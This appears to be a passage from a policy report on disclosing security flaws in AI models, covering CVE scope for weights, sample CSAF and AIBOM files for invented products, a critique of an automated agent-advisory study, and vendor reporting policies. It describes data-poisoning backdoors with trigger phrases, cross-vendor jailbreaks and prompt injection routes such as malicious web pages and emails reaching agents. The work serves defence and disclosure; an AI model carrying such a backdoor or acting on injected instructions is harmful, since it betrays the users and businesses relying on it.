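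NVIDIA makes one exception, for backdoors that an attacker creates by adding malicious examples to a model's training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. NVIDIA accepts that a CVE ID may be justified in this case because the resulting weights are a specific file that people can identify and track. Even then, it would often prefer to check where data and models came from.

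### The case for

The security company Palo Alto Networks wants the CVE Program to cover harmful objects such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets, which it says the program's traditional focus on vulnerabilities leaves out. The company's *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that security teams would adopt an extension of the existing system faster than a new scheme because they already rely on CVE IDs. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise encourages people to share AI vulnerabilities through existing channels.

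*No CVE, No Problem*, from Zafran, another security company, focuses more on the lack of common names. If every researcher describes the same data-poisoning attack differently, defenders have trouble writing detection rules or setting deadlines for fixes.

Others have looked for a way to divide the work between existing and new systems. *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities*, a talk by Kian and Ferguson (2025) of the research organisation RAND, compared AI flaws with the categories in CVE, CWE and CVSS and discussed two emerging disclosure frameworks. *Building Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) at the software company Red Hat, proposed assigning CVE IDs in the usual way to security flaws in models and using a separate numbering system for safety problems.

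Perhaps the best argument for giving CVE IDs to flaws in weights is that the CVE program already assigns a single ID to a vulnerability in shared code. If 500 companies build products on the same flawed weights, NVIDIA's approach could produce 500 IDs, or more likely none, since most of those companies won't know about the flaw. A single ID for the flaw in the weights would let them all look it up. This argument depends on the weights having a publisher who can confirm the flaw and release improved weights.

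### A jailbreak, a leaked record and a backdoor

Suppose a particular paragraph of nonsense makes a downloadable model write malware that its developer trained it to refuse. NVIDIA would not give this flaw a CVE ID. Sidhpurwala and colleagues might give it one in extreme cases, because they count output as a loss of confidentiality if it could cause widespread damage and is not generally available to the public. Ordinary malware would probably not meet that definition.

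It is hard to assign CVE IDs to jailbreaks because one wording is rarely the whole flaw. If the developer retrains the model to resist one prompt, a different prompt may work the next day. The CVE Program wants each independently identifiable vulnerability to have its own ID, and in September 2026 its Board was preparing a vote to make this mandatory, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). But no one could reliably say whether two wordings exploit the same weakness in the weights or two different ones. A CVE ID would also lead users to expect a fix that the developer may not be able to provide. For these reasons, OpenAI's decision to exclude jailbreaks from its CVE policy is reasonable, as long as it handles the reports somewhere else.

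If a model recites a real patient's medical record when someone types the first few words, that is plainly a loss of confidentiality. NVIDIA would still call it normal behaviour, since any model can memorise some of its training data. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would compare the output with the model card, the developer's description of the model and its proper uses. If the card rules out revealing personal data, the output violates a stated policy.

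The case for an ID is stronger here than NVIDIA allows. Anyone with a copy of the model can reproduce the leak, and the developer can remove the record and train a replacement. A company that has built a public chatbot on the old weights needs to know this. The ID should go to the affected release, with a description that does not help readers extract the record. A general finding that the model memorises training data would not justify an ID, because it would apply to nearly every model and users would learn nothing new from it.

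The backdoored model is the easiest of these cases, at least when a trusted developer was the victim. If someone slips poisoned examples into the training data of a model that checks invoices, so that it approves any invoice containing a certain phrase, the developer can confirm the problem and train a clean version. Users can then identify the affected weights by name and replace them. NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks could both support assigning a CVE ID in this case.

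If the publisher planted the backdoor, however, the model resembles the malicious files on Hugging Face, whose authors will never fix them. An ID would still give everyone a common name for the file, as Palo Alto Networks wants, but the CVE Program would be cataloguing malware as well as mistakes. A list of known malicious files and prompt removal by the hosting site would help users more than an ID would. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether the publisher planted the backdoor or was itself attacked.

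### The CVE Program's unfinished guidance

The CVE Program has been discussing its position for more than three years. In July 2023, a Board member asked whether the next edition of the CNA rules could settle the matter. The answer was that the Board needed "more time to get AI/ML right" (CVE Program, 2023).

The following month, speakers invited from NVIDIA and Microsoft divided an AI product into the application, the framework and the model, and told the Board that most attacks could be stopped in the application. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2023), the discussion also raised the possibility that CNAs did not realise they could already assign CVE IDs to machine-learning vulnerabilities. The notes cite the Proofpoint record as an example.

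An AI Working Group took shape in 2024. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for August describe the four topics it was considering:

- Vulnerabilities in AI tools, which the group considered straightforward.
- Poor output, and whether it could ever deserve a CVE ID.
- Models used outside the field they were trained for, such as a medical model that gives bad business advice.
- Hosted AI services that change daily or more often, which makes it hard to say what version was vulnerable.

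A 2024 CVE Program workshop also discussed whether a model that writes vulnerable code is itself vulnerable. The *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* mention the difficulty but don't give an answer. In most cases, the CVE ID should go to the program that contains the vulnerable code, because its maintainers can fix it and its users are the people at risk.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for December record one Board member's worry that outside organisations would decide the scope of CVE for AI if the program did not do so soon. By then the group had grown to 30 members and was preparing a survey about what should qualify.

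On 1 October 2025, the group presented the CVE Board with a draft playbook to help organisations that release AI products decide when to assign CVE IDs. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) only outline the playbook. It focused on prompt injection and vulnerabilities in loading model files, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, though it leaves room for exceptions. Board members asked for a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and liked the idea of adding worked examples to the CVE website. They had not decided whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post.

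It is unclear whether the program has published the playbook since then. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a large public forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities. CNAs therefore still have to decide for themselves whether a flaw in weights qualifies, and two of them could reasonably disagree about the same kind of flaw.

General types of flaw may be easier to agree on. People from both programs set up a CWE AI Working Group to find AI-related weaknesses missing from the CWE catalogue. CWE entries do not need an owner or a fix, so they can cover the problems that troubled the CERT/CC analysts. In 2020, Spring and colleagues found only one entry about attacks on machine learning, which covered recognition systems that handle deliberately altered inputs badly. They compared the catalogue with another research team's list of 11 such attacks and suggested that it needed at least ten more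 entries.

### How many CVE Records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE Records from 2021 to 2025. The study used a group of AI agents in an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The agents sorted the records into three categories:

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
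|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Conventional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI, meaning attacks on how AI itself works | 0.52% | 670 |

The agents then matched the adversarial records to NIST's list of types of attack on AI. Some types hardly appeared, although disclosures of adversarial vulnerabilities had increased since 2024.

These figures support the working group's view that CVE mostly deals with the software around models. They do not show that flaws in weights are rare, because the count excludes any flaw to which no CNA will assign an identifier. Short descriptions also give a classifier little information, and Maugeri recommends that future studies use the full advisories and more capable language models.

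The adversarial count is especially sensitive to misclassification because the category is small. If the agents wrongly put 0.5% of the other records into it, they would add about 640 false entries, nearly as many as the category contains. The total is therefore best treated as a rough indication of scale.

Definitions can change the count even more. NIST's list includes prompt injection, which usually involves an application as well as a model. Someone who counted only flaws in trained models, and looked only at older records, could find as few as two, such as the Proofpoint and Face ID records. They could also reasonably exclude Proofpoint, which would leave one.

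### An advisory without a CVE ID

A developer does not have to wait for the CVE Program to decide, because CSAF advisories do not require CVE IDs. Suppose that the invoice-checking model is called Clerk and comes from an invented developer, Example Models. With an ordinary header, the advisory for the backdoor could continue like this:

```json
"product_tree": {
  "full_product_names": [
    {
      "product_id": "CLERK-1.2",
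      "name": "Example Models Clerk 1.2",
      "product_identification_helper": {
        "hashes": [{
          "filename": "model.safetensors",
          "file_hashes": [{
            "algorithm": "sha256",
            "value": "4f1c9a7be02d5386a1e47c0b9d62f8355be07a1c3d94e6f28a0b7c5d1e3f6092"
          }]
        }],
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-models/clerk@9b2e6c0d41f7a8353e5d90c17fa264be08d3c57a"
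      }
    },
    {
      "product_id": "CLERK-1.3",
      "name": "Example Models Clerk 1.3"
    }
  ]
},
"vulnerabilities": [{
  "ids": [{
    "system_name": "Example Models security tracker",
    "text": "EM-2026-004"
  }],
  "notes": [{
    "category": "description",
    "text": "Poisoned training data makes Clerk approve any invoice that contains a trigger phrase."
  }],
  "product_status": {
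    "known_affected": ["CLERK-1.2"],
    "fixed": ["CLERK-1.3"]
  },
  "remediations": [{
    "category": "vendor_fix",
    "details": "Switch to Clerk 1.3 and recheck all invoices that Clerk 1.2 approved.",
    "product_ids": ["CLERK-1.2"]
  }]
}]
```

The developer's own tracking number replaces the CVE ID. The instruction to recheck old invoices matters as much as the new version, since replacing the model does not reverse its earlier decisions.

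The description does not reveal the trigger phrase. Customers could use the phrase to search their past invoices, but publishing it would let anyone exploit the copies still in use. Example Models could first share it with customers in an advisory with restricted access.

If a flaw has no CVE ID, the NVD will not list it, so US agencies may have no duty to act. A CSAF advisory can still deliver the warning, but it cannot provide an identifier that everyone else will use. If a second company finds the same backdoor in a product built on Clerk, it may publish its own advisory under its own number, and software will not link the two.

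### Copies, fine-tuned models and merged models

The advisory identifies Clerk 1.2 by a hash and a package URL. The URL points to a repository on Hugging Face and, after the @ sign, to one commit. An inventory that records only the repository's name could confuse Clerk 1.2 with 1.3, because developers often replace the files in a repository without changing its name.

Both identifiers work for people who download Clerk and leave it alone. Many people modify a model before using it:

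| What someone does to Clerk 1.2 | Does the hash still match? | Does the package URL still match? | Is the backdoor still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads an exact copy to another site | Yes | No | Yes |
| Converts it to another file format | No | Only if the inventory records the source | Yes, if the numbers stay the same |
| Compresses it by storing each number less precisely | No | Only if the inventory records the source | Probably, but it needs a test |
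| Fine-tunes it, meaning trains it further on new data | No | No, if published as a new model | Possibly |
| Adds an adapter, a small file of changes applied to the original weights | Yes, for the original file | Yes, for the original file | Possibly |
| Merges it with another model by combining their weights | No | No | Possibly |

Developers often split the weights of large models into several files. Each file has its own hash, so the advisory should list every hash.

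Spring and colleagues ran into a similar problem with one of the models that the T-shirt fooled. Its creators first released it for one programming environment and later for another, and other people rebuilt it for several more. Some of these versions might be similar enough to share a CVE ID, but somebody would have to find them and decide which ones.

The most useful fact about a modified copy of Clerk is which model it was made from. If a company's AIBOM records that its model began as Clerk 1.2, a program can flag the model when the advisory comes out. This works only if everyone in the chain kept a record. A company might fine-tune a merged model that someone else made from Clerk and never see the name Clerk. CSAF does not help much here, since its categories for relationships between products cover components and installation but not "trained from".

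Being derived from a backdoored model also does not prove that a fine-tuned model still has the backdoor. Further training can weaken it, remove it or leave it intact, so `under_investigation` is a sensible starting status. The fine-tuned model's publisher can then test it with the trigger phrase and mark it as affected or not affected. A negative test shows only that the known phrase no longer works in the inputs tried, and the attacker may have planted other trigger phrases.

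If the publisher concludes that the model is safe, none of VEX's five standard reasons for "not affected" quite fits, because they refer to vulnerable components and code. The closest is probably `vulnerable_code_not_present`, but a backdoor is spread across a model's weights, so there is no specific piece of code to check for. Describing the tests in prose would be more honest than using the label.

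### Red Hat's proposal for safety hazards

Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed labels that suit models better. Their Hazards Exposure eXchange (HEX) format would adapt VEX to safety problems, which they call hazards. A hazard is unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended purpose and scope, such as harmful or biased output, and need not involve a security breach.

HEX would keep the four VEX statuses and identify where a hazard came from by something like a commit, together with the stage of development that introduced it. A publisher could give reasons such as these for saying that a model or product is unaffected:

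- `tuned_out`: further training has removed the behaviour.
- `guardrails_in_place`: filters or other controls around the model block it.
- `model_use_not_approved`: the hazard arises only in a use that the developer has not approved.

The publisher of a fine-tuned Clerk would need the label `tuned_out`, but would have to support it with evidence from tests. `guardrails_in_place` is riskier, since filters around a model often fail against new wording. `model_use_not_approved` describes how people should use a model, which may differ from how they do use it.

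Each hazard would get a number similar to a CVE ID, called a CFE, for "Common Flaws and Exposures". A neutral committee would assign the numbers, and a separate panel would settle disputes between finders and developers. The panel might need to look at statistics, because one biased answer proves little. A finder would have to show a pattern, and the developer could object that the finder had chosen unrepresentative examples.

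Whether a flaw counts as a hazard would depend on the model card, because hazards are defined relative to the model's stated purpose. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want every card to list the problems that the developer does not intend to fix. In one of their examples, a model is released with no protections and its card excludes prompt injection from scope. Such exclusions warn customers, but they also let a developer avoid hazard reports by promising very little. Customers would therefore need to read the card before taking a short list of hazards as a good sign.

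HEX still seems to be only a proposal. Sidhpurwala and colleagues said it needed more research, including on the list of reasons, before the industry could use it. Meanwhile, a publisher that has removed a backdoor through further training can say so in the free text of an ordinary VEX statement.

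## An experiment in generating advisories for AI agents automatically

An advisory about the backdoored Clerk model helps a company only if the company knows that its own model came from Clerk. Someone must then work out whether the flaw matters in the company's product. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate that second step for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions. The system combines an inventory of the agent, called an AIBOM, with a record of what the agent did while running, then writes a VEX statement without human help. The quality of its results is limited by the quality of the AIBOM.

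### What an AIBOM records

To an SBOM's list of software packages, an AIBOM adds the model, the model's parent, the datasets and ideally the prompts and tools. In CycloneDX, one of the two main inventory formats, a model is a component with its own type. If a company fine-tuned Clerk on hotel invoices, its entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "clerk-hotels",
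  "version": "1.0",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "clerk",
      "version": "1.2"
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-classification",
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "hotel-invoices" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The dataset has its own entry elsewhere in the file, and `ref` points to it. The `pedigree` field provides the "trained from" link that CSAF lacks. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* likewise uses the field to link a text-to-speech model to its underlying phoneme model.

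The other main format is SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Since version 3.0, it has had separate fields for AI models and datasets, and it links models to datasets with relationships such as `trainedOn`. Both formats can describe a model's origins, but neither requires suppliers to disclose them.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of what an AIBOM should contain. It has 50 elements in seven groups:

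| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The AIBOM itself | 10 | Author, date, signature |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, data flows between them |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, version, hash, training methods |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Frameworks and tools, link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Controls in use, where to find known vulnerabilities |
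| Performance | 2 | Robustness tests, uptime |

These are in addition to the elements of an ordinary SBOM. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is the current baseline for those ordinary elements.

The G7 list has gaps that matter for agents. It has no element for prompts or for an agent's tools, although tools appear among the examples for other elements. The working group considered an element for how much an agent can decide on its own, which would help judge the damage from an attack, but left it out because countries may handle the subject differently. A model's parentage goes in a general description along with its abilities and limitations, so a program looking for models derived from Clerk might have to search through prose.

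The G7 elements are also voluntary. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a list nobody has to follow cannot serve as a minimum. It also argues that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. It proposes starting with a shorter list, mainly names, versions, hashes, suppliers, licences and parentage. Many of the largest AI developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the memo recommends that suppliers explicitly mark missing information as unknown. Customers could then distinguish a model that has no parent from one whose supplier will not disclose its parent.

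### How complete AIBOMs are in practice

The largest available test suggests that most public models come with too little documentation for a full AIBOM. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran an OWASP tool that builds an AIBOM from a model's public page and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and the highest was 68.7.

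| Category | Average completeness |
|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% |
| Basic information about the model | 82% |
| External links | 68% |
| Metadata | 40% |
| Model card | 20% |

The tool can fill in the required fields itself, since they are things like the format version and a serial number, so the perfect score for them is less impressive than it looks. Every AIBOM also had a name, version and package URL for its model, which is enough to match an advisory about that exact model. But only 39% named any datasets, so if someone discovered that a popular dataset was poisoned, a search of these AIBOMs would miss most of the models trained on it.

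A tool generated these AIBOMs from the outside, so a developer with access to its own training records could do much better. The tool may also have overlooked information on the page. However, the score measures whether a field is filled in, not whether its contents are true, so the average of 54.3 could overstate how much of an AIBOM a customer can rely on.

An AIBOM describes what a system is made of. Friedman and Leiserson point out that even a complete one cannot capture how an agent behaves at a given moment, because agents fetch outside data and call tools as they run. Radanliev and colleagues tried to add this information.

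### From inventory to signed advisory

Radanliev and colleagues built a process with six steps:

1. **Record the environment.** Before the agent starts, the system lists its packages, models, prompts and tools. It also records the security rules in force, such as which outside addresses the agent may contact. It identifies each file by a hash or an exact version, then signs the whole record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
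2. **Watch the agent run.** A separate monitoring program runs alongside the agent and logs the libraries it loads, the tools it calls, its network connections and its level of privilege.
3. **Look up known vulnerabilities.** The system searches OSV and GitHub's advisory database for the package URLs and CPE names in the inventory. It adds EPSS forecasts and checks CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities.
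4. **Apply the rule.** The system decides whether each vulnerability affects the agent.
5. **Write the advisory.** The system produces a signed CSAF 2.0 file in the VEX profile. The file includes the reason for the decision and hashes of the evidence.
6. **Replay.** The system recreates the recorded environment, runs the agent again and checks that it gets the same advisory.

Radanliev and colleagues assign this work to three existing projects for connecting AI agents: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Agent2Agent and AGNTCY. An ordinary MCP server connects models to tools and can't be expected to record an environment like this.

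The rule in step 4 has three conditions:

- **Presence:** the vulnerable component is in the inventory.
- **Activation:** the agent used the component during the run.
- **Feasibility:** the security rules would let an attack work.

If all three hold, the agent is "affected". If any of them fails, it is "not affected". A patched component counts as "fixed".

An ordinary scanner checks only whether a vulnerable component is present, which causes false alarms. Radanliev and colleagues give the example of a web-request library that an agent needs only for an optional tool. If the agent's network rules block all outside connections, an attack that depends on one cannot work, and the alert wastes an administrator's time.

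The system handles only vulnerabilities already in a database, so it would not have discovered EchoLeak. It covers poisoned training data like Clerk's only if the data leads to something the monitor can detect when the agent runs.

### One component in four runs

Suppose that an invented company, Example Travel, runs an agent called TripDesk that answers travellers' questions. One of its tools opens web pages using a library called `pagefetch`. Version 1.4 of the library has a vulnerability that lets a malicious web page run code on the agent's machine, and version 1.5 fixes it. TripDesk still has version 1.4. The rule's answer depends on what happens during the recorded run:

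| What happens in the run | Present? | Used? | Attack feasible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripDesk opens a web page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Affected |
| No traveller asks a question that needs a web page | Yes | No | Yes | Not affected |
| TripDesk tries to open a page, but a network rule blocks all outside connections | Yes | Yes | No | Not affected |
| TripDesk opens a page, but the monitor loses the log entry | Yes | No record | Yes | Not affected |

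The software is identical in all four runs. For the second one, the main part of the advisory could be:

```json
"vulnerabilities": [{
  "ids": [{
    "system_name": "pagefetch security tracker",
    "text": "PF-2026-003"
  }],
  "notes": [{
    "category": "description",
    "text": "A malicious web page can run code through pagefetch 1.4."
  }],
  "product_status": {
    "known_not_affected": ["TRIPDESK-LONDON"]
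  },
  "threats": [{
    "category": "impact",
    "details": "The monitor saw no call to pagefetch in run 118.",
    "product_ids": ["TRIPDESK-LONDON"]
  }]
}]
```

This file would pass validation because the VEX profile accepts a reason in prose. The standard label `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` would be false, because it means that the product can never run the code. Example Travel knows only that TripDesk did not run it on one occasion.

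The product ID refers to a single installation in London because the result depends on that installation's network rules and on what its users asked. Another customer could have the same version of TripDesk with an open network. The method therefore suits an organisation assessing its own systems better than a vendor writing one statement for all its customers.

### The test and its scores

Radanliev and colleagues tested the system on about 10,000 component entries. About 62% came from real container images (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run) and public SBOM collections. They generated the other 38% artificially to control the size and structure of the test systems, which ranged from 50 to 5,000 components. The entries matched 3,842 different CVE IDs and produced 6,120 cases, of which the rule labelled 41% "affected" and 59% "not affected".

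They then trained two standard machine-learning methods based on decision trees to predict the label from the inventory and the monitor's logs. They split the cases into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. For comparison, they scored static matching, which uses only the inventory.

| Measure | Meaning | Static matching | New system |
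|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the cases it calls "affected", the share with that label | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | Of the cases labelled "affected", the share it finds | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Two common shortcuts did worse than static matching. Treating every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more as "affected" gave an F1 of 0.74, and ranking by EPSS forecast alone gave 0.69.

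Including AI parts in the inventory also affected the results. About 22% of the entries were models, prompts, tools and similar items that an ordinary SBOM would omit or describe poorly. Radanliev and colleagues report that the classification changed for 31% of these entries. In some cases, no active prompt led the agent to the vulnerable code. In others, network rules cut off a tool, or the vulnerable library that served the model had no address an attacker could reach.

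### What the scores measure

The F1 of 0.93 shows that the trained models usually agree with the three-condition rule, which produced the labels. Nobody attacked the agents to find out which vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit, so we don't know how often the models are right about that. Their agreement with the rule is not very surprising, since they worked from the same kind of evidence.

The comparison with static matching has the same problem, because the choice of rule largely determined which method would score higher. Static matching ignores two of the rule's three conditions, so it had to disagree with the rule whenever one of those two failed. If the labels had come from a rule that called every unpatched component "affected", static matching would have scored close to 1.0 and the new system would have looked worse.

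Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent labels, because none are consistently available for AI systems, and that they measured internal consistency instead of real-world accuracy. In the abstract, they mention "controlled experimental conditions" but report the F1-score without explaining where the labels came from, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily misunderstand the score.

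A panel of twelve specialists from universities, industry and standards bodies provides some outside evidence. They reviewed 250 advisories and agreed with one another well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Radanliev and colleagues report that reviewers found the high-priority alerts more useful than the low-priority ones in 86% of sampled cases, but not how often the panel agreed with the system's classifications. The panel included people from Oxford and Cisco, where two of the paper's four authors work. Experts reading an advisory can also share a mistaken assumption about what an agent will do, and an actual attack would expose it.

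A better test would use real agents containing vulnerabilities that have working exploits, and let attackers try both those exploits and prompts designed to trigger the vulnerable code. The most useful figure would be the share of "not affected" results that attackers proved wrong.

The study is still useful as an engineering demonstration because it shows that software can turn an inventory and logs into a valid, signed CSAF file without anyone writing it by hand. Monitoring slowed the agents by an average of 8.4%, and the largest test system took about 14 minutes to process, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. All 100 replays produced the same advisory as the original run, which lets an auditor check that a company applied the rule honestly to its records. Most customers have no comparable way to check a vendor's "not affected" statement today.

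The study also indicates roughly how many alerts depend on facts missing from an inventory. Of the vulnerabilities found, 28% required an outside network connection, 19% required extra privileges and 14% required the agent to run code generated at runtime. An administrator could often rule these out by checking the agent's security settings, even without the rest of the system.

### Figures that do not fit together

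Several of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile:

| Reported result | What other figures in the paper imply |
|---|---|
| The system cut false positives by 37% to 42% | The precision and recall scores imply a cut of about 89% |
| AIBOM data, runtime logs and security rules raised precision by about 9, 12–15 and 6–8 points | These add up to at least 27 points, but precision rose by only 25, from 0.71 to 0.96 |
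| Static matching had a precision of 0.71 | If it flagged every match, and 41% of the cases were "affected", its precision would be 0.41 |
| The result changed in 31% of AI-specific cases | Static matching flagged all of these vulnerabilities and the new system cleared 54% of them, so 54% should have changed |

Radanliev and colleagues also define the 31% in two ways, as a share of AI-specific artefacts and as a share of the vulnerabilities in them. The first definition cannot be right if only 17% of the artefacts had a known vulnerability, as they also report, because artefacts without one had no classification to change.

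They say they avoided language models in the main evaluation, but they also report exactly the same precision, recall and F1 for an earlier test that used such models. It is unclear whether these were two experiments or one.

Some of the mismatches may come from different subsets of the data. The data statement by Radanliev and colleagues refers readers to the article, its supplementary material and the corresponding author, but names no public repository. Until an outsider recalculates the results, the exact sizes of the improvements are unreliable. Their direction is more reliable, since a rule that requires two conditions in addition to presence can only reduce the number of alerts.

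### When the evidence is missing

The fourth TripDesk run is the most worrying because the agent used the vulnerable library and the system still cleared it. The rule treats an event with no record as one that did not happen.

Radanliev and colleagues tested the rule on incomplete evidence by deleting 5% to 20% of the inventory entries and 10% to 30% of the logged events. They found that it leaned towards "not affected" when evidence was missing. They call this "conservative" and the rule a "reliable safety floor". The rule is conservative about raising alerts, but a security team would normally use the word for the opposite policy of assuming that a system is vulnerable until evidence shows it is not. An unnecessary patch usually wastes some time, while a wrong "not affected" gives the administrator a signed statement that justifies leaving a vulnerable system alone.

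Even modest gaps in the logs can matter. Suppose the rule marks TripDesk as affected only if the log shows both a call to the tool and an outside connection, and that each event happens once. If the monitor loses each event with probability *q*, independently of the other, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − *q*)². The rule would then wrongly clear TripDesk 19% of the time if 10% of events were lost, and 51% of the time if 30% were lost. An agent that opens hundreds of pages would leave more evidence, so this error is most likely for tools that the agent rarely uses.

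The published results do not show how often this happened. Radanliev and colleagues report that the trained models' precision fell by less than five points with incomplete data, but precision reflects only the share of flagged problems that are false alarms. Missing more real problems would lower recall, which they do not report for this test.

VEX already has a suitable status for these cases, `under_investigation`, which the rule never uses. A safer version would have three outcomes:

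| Evidence | Status |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | `known_affected` |
| There is positive evidence that an attack cannot work | `known_not_affected` |
| Anything else, including gaps in the logs | `under_investigation` |

This would leave administrators with more open cases, undoing some of the reduction in alerts. They could still use the logs to decide what to patch first, since a vulnerable library that an agent uses every day is usually more urgent than one it has never called.

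### Whether one run shows what an agent can do

Complete logs would not solve the problem in the second TripDesk run, where no traveller asked for a web page. An attacker who knows about the `pagefetch` vulnerability can ask TripDesk to summarise a malicious page. If TripDesk also reads email, the attacker could put the request in a message, much as Aim did with Copilot. The agent would then call the library, making the "not affected" advisory wrong.

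Ordinary programs have this problem too, because tests cover only the inputs that the testers tried. Engineers can partly compensate by reading the code and tracing which functions can call which others. Such tracing is harder with an agent, because the model decides which tool to call based on text that may come from a stranger. It is harder still when the agent writes and runs its own code.

More runs with typical questions would help only a little, because an attacker would not ask a typical question. Replaying the run does not help, because it only confirms that the system reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence, which may be too narrow.

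Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss ways to attack an agent if they did not come up during the run, and they leave the analysis of malicious prompts to future work. For an agent that takes instructions from outsiders, this limitation affects the central claim, because "the agent did not use this component" is one of the three grounds on which the rule clears a vulnerability.

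The rule's third condition is much better evidence. In the third TripDesk run, a network rule blocked every outside connection. The block applies whatever the model outputs, so an attacker cannot remove it by manipulating the model. This resembles the more dependable kind of repair for EchoLeak, which uses ordinary code to close the route by which data leaves.

A block has to cover every route, though. Many companies let their agents contact a short list of trusted services, but EchoLeak sent stolen data out through one of Microsoft's own. A malicious page could also reach TripDesk through a trusted site that lets users upload files. Example Travel would need to try to get around the block, not just confirm that the setting is on.

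It would also need to withdraw the "not affected" statement as soon as someone changed the network rules. A program can compare the signed record of the environment with the current settings and reopen the case if they differ. With that check, Example Travel could reasonably mark the London installation as not affected because of the block. If the only evidence is that TripDesk did not open a web page during the run, the company should install `pagefetch` 1.5.

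## How flaws are reported to AI companies and shared among them

The system that Radanliev and colleagues built depends on someone first reporting each vulnerability. A person who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually knows which vendor to tell. But an AI flaw can affect several competing companies at once, each with its own rules about which flaw reports it accepts, and a company that receives a report rarely shares it with the others.

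### One report for eight companies

In early 2025, two people each reported a jailbreak to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), one jailbreak worked on the services of eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and the other worked on seven of the eight. Each worked with almost the same wording on every service it affected. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity, but thought an attack was more likely because they worked on so many services.

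CERT/CC contacted five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published its note on 25 April. Most therefore had seven weeks to respond, but X had only 17 days. The note gives no date for Microsoft.

CERT/CC writes that various vendors sent statements and changed their services. The only statement in the note is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, even though its description of the problem includes DeepSeek among the services where that jailbreak worked. It lists six other companies as "unknown".

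CERT/CC also published the note as a CSAF file, which is more misleading than the web page. The product tree has one entry, "DeepSeek Products", and the only product status in the file is `known_not_affected`. A program reading those fields would find DeepSeek marked as safe from one jailbreak and no entry for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The file has no CVE ID, severity score or remediation. The CSAF status `under_investigation` would suit the six companies that sent no statement, but CERT/CC warns in the file that its notes support only "affected" and "not affected".

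Even so, reporting to CERT/CC saved the finders a lot of work, because one report reached at least seven companies. CERT/CC can also call on AI specialists. Its parent body, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, decided in summer 2023 that it needed an AI Security Incident Response Team, and described the team's early lessons at a conference in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

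### Which flaws AI vendors want to hear about

A finder who wants to report a flaw directly to the companies may have nobody to contact. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors from the research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each vendor's reporting policy in its `security.txt` file, on bug bounty platforms (sites where companies pay outsiders for vulnerability reports) and with search engines.

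One study found no reporting channel for 96 of the AI vendors it examined, or 36%. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% had a policy but did not pay, and the remaining 8% offered little more than an email address. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and 8% lacked a channel.

Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular types of flaw. These are some of the results:

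| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because so few policies mention AI, and one large vendor could alter a row noticeably by changing its policy. Still, vendors clearly prefer reports about stolen data or models to reports about what a model writes. The two people who went to CERT/CC had found the kind of flaw that vendors exclude second most often, after hallucinations.

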